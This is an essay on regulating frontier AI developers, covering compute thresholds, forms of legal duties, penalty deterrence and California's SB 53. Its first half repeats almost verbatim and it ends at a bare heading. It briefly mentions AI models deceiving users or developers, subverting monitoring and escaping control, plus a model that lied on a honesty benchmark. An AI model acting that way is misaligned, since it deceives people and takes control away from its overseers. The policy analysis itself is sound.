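# Regulatory models for frontier AI developers: standards, interpretation and enforcement

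## What a regulatory model consists of

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties on the same companies. Each regime combines a standard (what a company must do or achieve), a way of interpreting the standard where its wording is unclear, and a way of enforcing it. A demanding standard has little effect if the company alone decides what it means, or if breaking it has almost no consequences.

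In the US state laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A deployer uses an AI system, or offers it to others, without having trained the underlying model. For example, a bank that runs its customer service on a rented model is a deployer. The company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to users, as Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026), and the two control different things. The bank can restrict what its customers ask, but it can't control how the developer trained the model and usually can't find out. The state laws concentrate on developers because they are meant to address catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

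### The model, its use or the company

A legislature has to decide what brings someone under the law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes three possible targets: the model, its use, and the company that builds it.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, targeted models. It would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and, after an amendment, more than $100 million in computing costs. This approach is appealing because it burdens only a handful of developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they like.

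HB 1709, a Texas bill from the 2025 session, targeted uses of AI. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users whenever an AI system made decisions that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill's definition of a decision as broad enough to cover an employer who posts a job advertisement on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees it. Their more basic objection is that if a model has learned to deceive people, it learned this in training, and the user is badly placed to notice or fix the problem and may be the one deceived.

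They prefer to target the company. Their sample statute covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that some of the worst failures arise from how a company operates, not from the properties of any model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system, each below any threshold.

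A company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, but courts and regulators already have tests for common control, and the maneuver would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. A harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, whose spending would never reach $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based regulation might then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for the models it would leave out. This is a large concession because costs in this industry normally fall.

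In practice, legislatures have mixed the targets. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer if it trains a single model using more than 10^26 operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). If the company and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework (its written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks). Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. It can cover a company's security and internal governance, but it still depends on counting operations correctly.

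### Why laws count computation, and what the count leaves out

Training computation is a practical trigger for regulation because, for a given type of model, it correlates strongly with capability. Toner and Fist (2023), in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, add that it is fairly easy to define and verify. A computation threshold also exempts small developers automatically, because they cannot afford large training runs. Companies can know before training whether the law will apply, which Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat as a basic requirement. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would not meet this requirement, since capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training. It would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

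The problem is that compute thresholds stay fixed while the computation used to train frontier models grows. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the three US states use 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly released models above the lower threshold and 2 above the higher one as of April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 for the higher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training computation doubles about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold, the difference between the EU and US thresholds, in around 20 months.

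So the meaning of a fixed threshold slowly changes. Toner and Fist separate two senses of "frontier": models at the edge of what AI can do, and models above some level of danger. A law that starts out covering the first group ends up covering many models that are far from the edge. That is appropriate if those models are still dangerous, but otherwise the regulator is spreading a small staff over the wrong companies.

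A threshold based on training computation can also miss a more capable model while covering a weaker one. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding. A threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5. OpenAI had shifted effort from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to post-training, which refines its behavior and reasoning. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, new post-training methods let a developer match the performance of a $200 million pre-training run with a $20 million one. Epoch AI expected the dip in training computation to be temporary, and one model is not enough to show that training computation has stopped mattering.

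A wider gap is computation at the time of use, to which none of the threshold regimes in Ansari's survey attaches any obligation. A model can improve its results by answering a question many times and selecting the best answer, or by reasoning longer before it answers. In Ansari's example, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass would take perhaps 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering.

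Compute thresholds also depend on who counts the compute and how. For example, if a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, a regulator must decide whether the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total. It must also decide whether a failed run that engineers restart from a checkpoint counts twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such questions have several defensible answers, and that different states may choose different ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Toner and Fist expect creative accounting, which they compare to splitting bank deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold in US financial law.

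Schuett and colleagues describe computation as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, requiring a company to assess its model in depth if the model exceeds a computation threshold. That seems the right use for it, since some errors in both directions are acceptable in a filter if a more discriminating test follows.

### One risk, written four ways

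The next part of a regulatory model, after the filter, is the duty itself. A legislature might, for example, want to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, for a small fraction of what it cost to train. The legislature can write a duty to prevent this in at least four forms, illustrated below with invented wordings.

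| Form | Example of the duty | The company's task | The regulator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | "Encrypt all weights, and have two named employees approve every copy." | Install the listed controls and keep records | Know in advance which controls work, then inspect for them |
| Performance target | "An outside team with an ordinary employee's access must fail to extract the weights within 30 days." | Reach the result by any means and submit to the test | Design a test that resembles a real theft |
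| Principle | "Keep weights secure against theft." | Decide what "secure" requires and defend the decision | Judge each company's choice on its merits |
| Management-based duty | "Write, publish and follow a plan to prevent theft of weights." | Identify its own threats, choose measures and keep to them | Check that the plan exists and that the company follows it |

The prescriptive rule is easy to enforce, and a company can tell whether it complies. But a company that complies can still have its model weights stolen in a way the drafters did not anticipate. The rule also gives it no reason to develop a better defense than the one listed.

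A performance target lets developers choose their method, which encourages invention, but its effectiveness depends on the test used to check compliance. For example, a security test in which an outside team spends a month trying to steal a model may not show whether the developer could stop a foreign intelligence service. Regulators cannot rely on evidence from real thefts instead, because these should be rare and a single one may be enough to do the damage.

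The principle covers every route an attacker might take, including those nobody has thought of yet. But it creates uncertainty for the company and hard work for the regulator, who must understand a particular company's security well enough to say that it falls short.

A management-based duty assigns the analysis to the company, which has the relevant knowledge, and produces a written plan that outsiders can check the company's conduct against. But unless the statute also sets a minimum standard or lets the regulator reject a poor plan, a company can comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat management-based regulation as another name for principle-based regulation. The two differ in the case of weight theft, because a company that faithfully follows a feeble plan meets the management-based duty but breaches the principle.

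### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues argue that each requirement needs its own place on a spectrum from specific rules to abstract principles. They worked through nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. They concluded that reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what a government needs to know. Requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, because finding out what a model can do still depended more on skill than on established methods. They placed security requirements in the middle, because AI-specific attacks are poorly understood but national security agencies know a great deal about protecting secrets from capable thieves. Toner and Fist had likewise judged that, of the substantive safety requirements, protection against model theft was the closest to being ready for regulation,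 since existing standards for secure software largely apply.

For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build expertise. As good practice becomes established, the principles should become specific rules.

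The argument rests on seven assumptions. The first three are that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. The next two are that regulators lack expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write detailed rules. The last two are that companies' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

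These considerations do not all favor the same approach. If developers' incentives are bad, it may be unwise to let them interpret a vague duty, but the same developers would also look for loopholes in a precise one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it unresolved. I think it matters more whether regulators can judge what they see.

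## What a regulatory model consists of

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The field is young. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on these companies. Each regime combines a standard (what a company must do or achieve), a way to interpret the standard where its wording is open-ended, and a way to enforce it. A demanding standard changes little if the company alone decides what it means or if breaking it has almost no consequences.

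In the US state laws, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A deployer, such as a bank that runs its customer service on a rented model, uses an AI system or offers it to others without having trained the underlying model. The company that trains a model and the company that serves it to users are often different, as Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026), and they control different things. The bank can restrict what its customers ask, but it has no say over how the developer trained the model and usually no way to find out. The state laws concentrate on developers because they are meant to address catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

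### The model, its use or the company

A legislature has to decide what brings someone under the law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes three possible targets: the model, its use, and the company that builds it.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, targeted models. It would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, more than $100 million worth of computing to train. This approach is appealing because the burden falls on a handful of developers while everyone else may use the technology as they like.

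HB 1709, a Texas bill from the 2025 session, targeted uses of AI. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to produce risk management plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system made decisions that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill's definition of a decision as broad enough to cover an employer who advertises a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Their more basic objection is that if a model has learned to deceive people, it learned this in training, and the user, who may be the one deceived, is badly placed to notice or fix it.

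They prefer to target the company. Their sample statute covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that some of the worst failures come from what a company does rather than from the properties of any model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models, each below any threshold, together as one powerful system.

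A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have tests for common control, and that the maneuver would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They accept that company-based regulation might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, whose spending would never reach $1 billion. They say they have no very good answer for the models it would leave out. This is a large concession, because costs in this industry normally fall.

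In practice, legislatures have mixed the targets. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer if it trains one model using more than 10^26 operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). If it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it becomes a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework (its written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks). Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. It can cover a company's security and internal governance, but it still depends on counting operations correctly.

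### Why laws count computation, and what the count leaves out

Training computation has practical advantages as a trigger. For a given type of model it correlates strongly with capability, and Toner and Fist (2023), in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, add that it is fairly easy to define and verify. It also exempts small developers automatically, because they cannot afford training runs large enough to meet the threshold. Companies can also know before training whether the law will apply, and Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, list making this possible among the main challenges in defining a target. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would not let companies know in advance, since capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

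A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training computation grows. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and the three US states use 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted 2 publicly released models above the higher threshold and about 30 above the lower one as of April 2025. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 81 models above the higher threshold, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, and 165 above the lower one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training computation at about six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the difference between the EU and US thresholds, in around 20 months.

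Toner and Fist distinguish two senses of "frontier": models at the edge of what AI can do, and models above some level of danger. A law with a fixed threshold may start out covering models at the edge, but it gradually comes to cover many that are nowhere near it. This is appropriate if those models are still dangerous, but otherwise the regulator is spreading a small staff over the wrong companies.

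Training computation can also understate a model's capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less of it than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet outperformed it on many useful tasks such as coding. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. GPT-5 used less because OpenAI shifted effort from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to post-training, which refines its behavior and reasoning. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, new post-training methods let a developer match the performance of a $200 million pre-training run with a $20 million one. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, and one model does not show that training computation has stopped mattering.

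A wider gap is that none of the threshold regimes in Ansari's survey attaches any obligation to computation at the time of use. A model can use this computation to answer a question many times and select the best result, or to reason at greater length before answering. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering.

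A compute threshold also depends on who counts the compute and how. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, for example, the large model's compute might or might not count toward the small model's total. A failed run that engineers restart from a checkpoint might count once or twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such questions have several defensible answers, and that different states may choose different ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Toner and Fist expect creative accounting, and compare it to the way people split up bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 US reporting threshold.

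Schuett and colleagues describe computation as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. They present it only as a first filter, so a company whose model exceeds the threshold must then assess that model in depth. That seems the right use for it, because some errors in both directions are acceptable in a filter if a more discriminating assessment follows.

### One risk, written four ways

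The duty itself comes after the filter. For example, a legislature may want to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, for a small fraction of what it cost to train. The legislature can write a duty to prevent this in at least four forms. The wordings below are invented for illustration.

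| Form | Example of the duty | The company's task | The regulator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | "Encrypt all weights, and have two named employees approve every copy." | Install the listed controls and keep records | Know in advance which controls work, then inspect for them |
| Performance target | "An outside team with an ordinary employee's access must fail to extract the weights within 30 days." | Reach the result by any means and submit to the test | Design a test that resembles a real theft |
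| Principle | "Keep weights secure against theft." | Decide what "secure" requires and defend the decision | Judge each company's choice on its merits |
| Management-based duty | "Write, publish and follow a plan to prevent theft of weights." | Identify its own threats, choose measures and keep to them | Check that the plan exists and that the company follows it |

The prescriptive rule is easy to enforce, and a company knows exactly what it must do to comply. But the company can comply fully and still have its model weights stolen in a way the drafters did not anticipate. It also has little reason to develop a better defense than the one the rule requires.

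A performance target lets developers choose their own method, which encourages invention, but its value depends on how well the test measures performance. For example, if the target is to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service, a month of attempted break-ins by an outside team may miss weaknesses that the service could exploit. Regulators cannot rely on evidence from real thefts instead, because such thefts should be rare and a single one may be enough to cause the harm the target is meant to prevent.

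The principle covers every route an attacker might take, including those nobody has thought of yet. But it creates uncertainty for the company and hard work for the regulator, who must understand a particular company's security well enough to say that it falls short.

A management-based duty assigns the analysis to the company, which has the relevant knowledge, and produces a written plan that outsiders can check its conduct against. But unless the statute also sets a minimum standard or lets the regulator reject a poor plan, a company can meet the duty by writing a weak plan and following it. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat management-based regulation as another name for principle-based regulation. The two differ for weight theft, because a company that faithfully follows a weak plan meets the management-based duty but breaches the principle.

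### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and argue that each requirement should be placed on it separately. They considered nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. They concluded that reporting requirements could already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what a government needs to know. Requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, because drawing out what a model can do still depended more on skill than on established methods. They placed security requirements in between, because AI-specific attacks are poorly understood but national security agencies know a great deal about protecting secrets from capable thieves. Toner and Fist had also judged protection against model theft to be closer to ready for regulation than testing or risk management, since existing standards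 for secure software largely apply.

For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend that legislators begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. They also recommend that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and that governments urgently build up expertise. As good practice becomes established, they think the principles should develop into specific rules.

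The argument rests on seven assumptions. The first three are that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The next two are that regulators lack expertise and information, and that they can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write detailed rules. The last two are that companies' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that the companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

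If developers' incentives are bad, it may be unwise to let them interpret a vague duty, but they would also look for loopholes in a precise one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't resolve it. It matters more whether regulators can judge what they see. In their 2024 chapter, Schuett and colleagues expected that regulators had, or would soon have, some of the necessary expertise. If a legislature enacts the principle but delays hiring experts, developers will interpret their own duties with nobody able to contradict them, which is quite different from what the chapter recommends.

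US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with detailed rules and moving toward principles beginning in the 1990s. But nuclear technology came out of the military, so its regulators began with more expertise than the industry they oversaw, whereas AI regulators begin with less expertise than the developers they oversee.

### Who reads the standard

The developer is the first to interpret a standard, because it must act before anyone complains. The regulator interprets it next, and communicates its interpretation through guidance documents, decisions in individual cases and private talks. Legislators may also leave details to standard-setting bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an appointed body is legally presumed to comply with the law, and a voluntary code of practice has a related role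 for frontier developers. Courts interpret the standard last, and only when someone brings a case.

Pragmatic interpretation means reading a duty in light of its purpose and the circumstances, so that developers may meet it in different ways as long as they achieve the required result. Suppose developers must prevent a well-funded criminal group from stealing their model weights. One developer owns its data centers and keeps the weights on machines with no outside connection. Another rents computing power and relies on encryption hardware and strict limits on how fast data can leave the building. A regulator can accept both arrangements if both would stop the group. If it accepts weaker protection from the second developer because stronger protection would delay a product launch, or because competitors do no better, it has lowered the required result. The two decisions can look alike from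 outside because in both the regulator declines to insist on a particular control.

No one can show that flexibility about the means has left the result unchanged unless the result is stated independently of the means. "Secure against theft" and an "acceptable" level of risk are both too vague for this. Guidance has to specify the attacker or the level of risk, because otherwise each accommodation can become the starting point for the next.

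Flexible interpretation also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, since an official who depends on a few companies for information and meets the same people every week may come to see problems as they do. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. That would ease the shortage of information but also place officials beside the people with the most to gain from persuading them.

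### Enforcement, and when a penalty deters

Governments can enforce standards before any violation by requiring a license, insurance or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Measures after a violation include fines, liability for damage and orders to withdraw a product. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to need several of these measures at once.

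*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how to order such measures. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base the regulator advises and persuades, and most cases end there. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and at the peak suspends or revokes the company's license. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down. They favor this graduated enforcement because companies break rules for different reasons. Punishing a company that misunderstood its duty wastes effort and breeds resentment, while persuasion achieves nothing with one that judged breaking the rule to be worth it. A regulator who starts low and escalates does not have to know beforehand which kind of company it faces.

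Companies take the early conversations at the bottom of the pyramid seriously because of the penalties higher up. If the worst penalty is a small fine, a calculating company can let the conversations drag on. A drastic penalty may be just as useless if the regulator would never use it. Banning a model that hundreds of millions of people rely on would hurt them as well as the developer, and the developer knows this. The regulator therefore needs intermediate penalties that are large enough to influence companies but moderate enough that it would be willing to impose them.

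How large is partly a matter of arithmetic. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). For a company that weighs only money, a penalty deters when

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the company pays the penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. It gains $100 million by skipping required security work to release a model early. It has a 25% chance of paying a penalty.

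| Penalty | Amount if the company pays | Expected penalty | Does it exceed the $100 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1 million | $1 million | $0.25 million | No |
| $1 million a day for 60 days | $60 million | $15 million | No |
| 3% of annual revenue | $600 million | $150 million | Yes |

Even if the regulator caught every violation, a company facing either of the two smaller penalties would pay $1 million or $60 million and keep the rest of its gain. With the revenue-based fine, breaking the rule would be unprofitable as long as the chance of paying stayed above about 17%. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so the total depends on how many violations a court counts. In this example, the court would have to count more than 400 to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

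The sum leaves out reputation and court orders, which both make the law a stronger deterrent than the table suggests. A public finding that a developer neglected its security may drive away customers and staff, and for some companies that is a larger threat than the fines. If a judge stopped all of this company's sales for a week, it would lose about $385 million in revenue, several times the total of the daily fines. But the law is a weaker deterrent if the regulator fines less than the maximum. With a 25% chance of having to pay, the company is deterred only if the fine exceeds $400 million, or 2% of revenue. If a regulator that could take 3% settles for 1%, the expected penalty falls to $50 million, half of what the company stood to gain.

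## California's SB 53: developers bound by their own safety plans

SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes a management-based duty on large frontier developers, who break the law if they don't follow their own published safety frameworks. California adopted this design after a stricter bill failed.

That bill, SB 1047, would have set a minimum standard. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. For a violation that caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, which would be up to $10 million for a model at the bill's $100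 million threshold.

In the veto message, Governor Newsom argued that a law triggered by a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up their approach as "trust but verify."

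Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they have much of the relevant expertise. Public bodies then verify what the developers say about their risks and precautions. Singer and colleagues see this as a response to a dilemma. A government that acts before it has much evidence may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits for more may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later laws.

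Companies were also lobbying. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) cited the Space Race in warning against rules that slow innovation, and favored a state approach that would keep companies within federal and global safety arrangements. SB 53 moves slightly in that direction because it lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

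### What the statute requires

As noted earlier, the thresholds are 10^26 operations and, for large developers, $500 million in revenue. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) settles one of the counting questions by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, so a developer can't escape by moving work from pre-training to post-training. The main duties are these:

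| Duty | Who owes it | Timing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | No later than release | The public |
| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
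| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. It must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model may cross them, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, handles internal governance and uses outside evaluators. The remaining subjects are how the developer draws on industry standards, when it updates the framework, and how it manages risks from internal use, such as a model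 getting around the company's oversight.

For almost all of this, SB 53 requires a plan that "describes" the developer's approach. A developer must have an approach to outside evaluation, for example, but the law doesn't say how much outside evaluation is enough. The transparency report works the same way. For a smaller frontier developer, it contains little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully report that none did.

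The definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. It excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

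SB 53 also sets a high bar for incident reporting. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's government might therefore not hear for months about the theft used as an example in the previous section, though it would surely want to know at once.

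Whistleblowing is one way around these limits. A developer may not punish employees for reporting concerns to a superior, the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

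Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which varies with severity up to the $1 million cap. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but has almost no revenue could train a model above the threshold. It would have to report incidents to the state, but it would not face this penalty if it failed to do so.

SB 53 provides for much less verification than the slogan suggests. It gives no agency the power to approve a framework or test a model, and it dropped SB 1047's annual audit. New York has since added a supervising office, and Illinois has added outside audits. California's Attorney General can still investigate. In October 2026, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and said the department was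 monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

A large developer violates SB 53 if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone was hurt or that the company's conduct was unsafe by some outside measure. The law makes a developer's voluntary promises legally binding, so the state does not have to write technical rules that it isn't yet equipped to write.

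Binding developers to their own safety plans also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models without independent testing. One developer's plan said an outside evaluator would test every such model, so it has broken the law. The other, whose plan promised only "appropriate" safeguards, probably hasn't.

Two cases show how much depends on the wording of a safety commitment. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts that a week later xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model. Google had made a vaguer promise, to run new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase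 in performance." In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first replied that the existing evaluations applied, and later that it had conducted additional ones. Anyone can check xAI's result against its 50% threshold, but Google's wording leaves room to argue about whether even an increase this large is material.

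Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has filed complaints against these companies, so this is a critic's account. But part of it is easy to check. OpenAI and Anthropic each now keep two documents, and the one each designated for SB 53 is the less demanding. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy was for years the industry's most detailed set of commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher says this framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

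OpenAI did something similar in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Parts of the newer document are specific. In cyber offense, for example, a model reaches the highest of three tiers if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The commitments around the tiers are looser. OpenAI estimates risks with them "where appropriate and practicable," it "may" seek input from outside experts, and most of its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory." It also promises to update its report on a model if something undermines the basis for calling the risks acceptable, but it limits this promise to models subject to the EU AI Act, for no obvious safety reason.

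SB 53 can't fully explain why the frameworks are vague, because companies wrote vague ones before any law bound them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The pairs of documents are better evidence of the law's effect, because both documents in each pair come from the same company at the same time.

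The fine is also too small to motivate companies much. Their lawyers are more likely to worry about an investigation, or a public finding that other plaintiffs could use. If so, raising the fine without setting minimum contents for safety plans would give companies more reason to write vague ones.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, says SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think it follows that companies should. In US accounting, for example, a private expert board writes the rules and a federal agency oversees it.

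A second reply is that the statute sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. The penalty also applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document," and a framework that says only that the company will consider thresholds as appropriate arguably doesn't describe how the company sets them. This minimum could become a serious constraint if the Attorney General chose to enforce it, but no court has yet said how little detail a framework can contain.

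SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. A company whose legally required framework is modest therefore risks breaking the law if it advertises strict precautions that it doesn't take. This is probably the best of the replies, because it also covers voluntary documents. However, the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company can avoid the ban by saying less.

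### Two complaints against OpenAI

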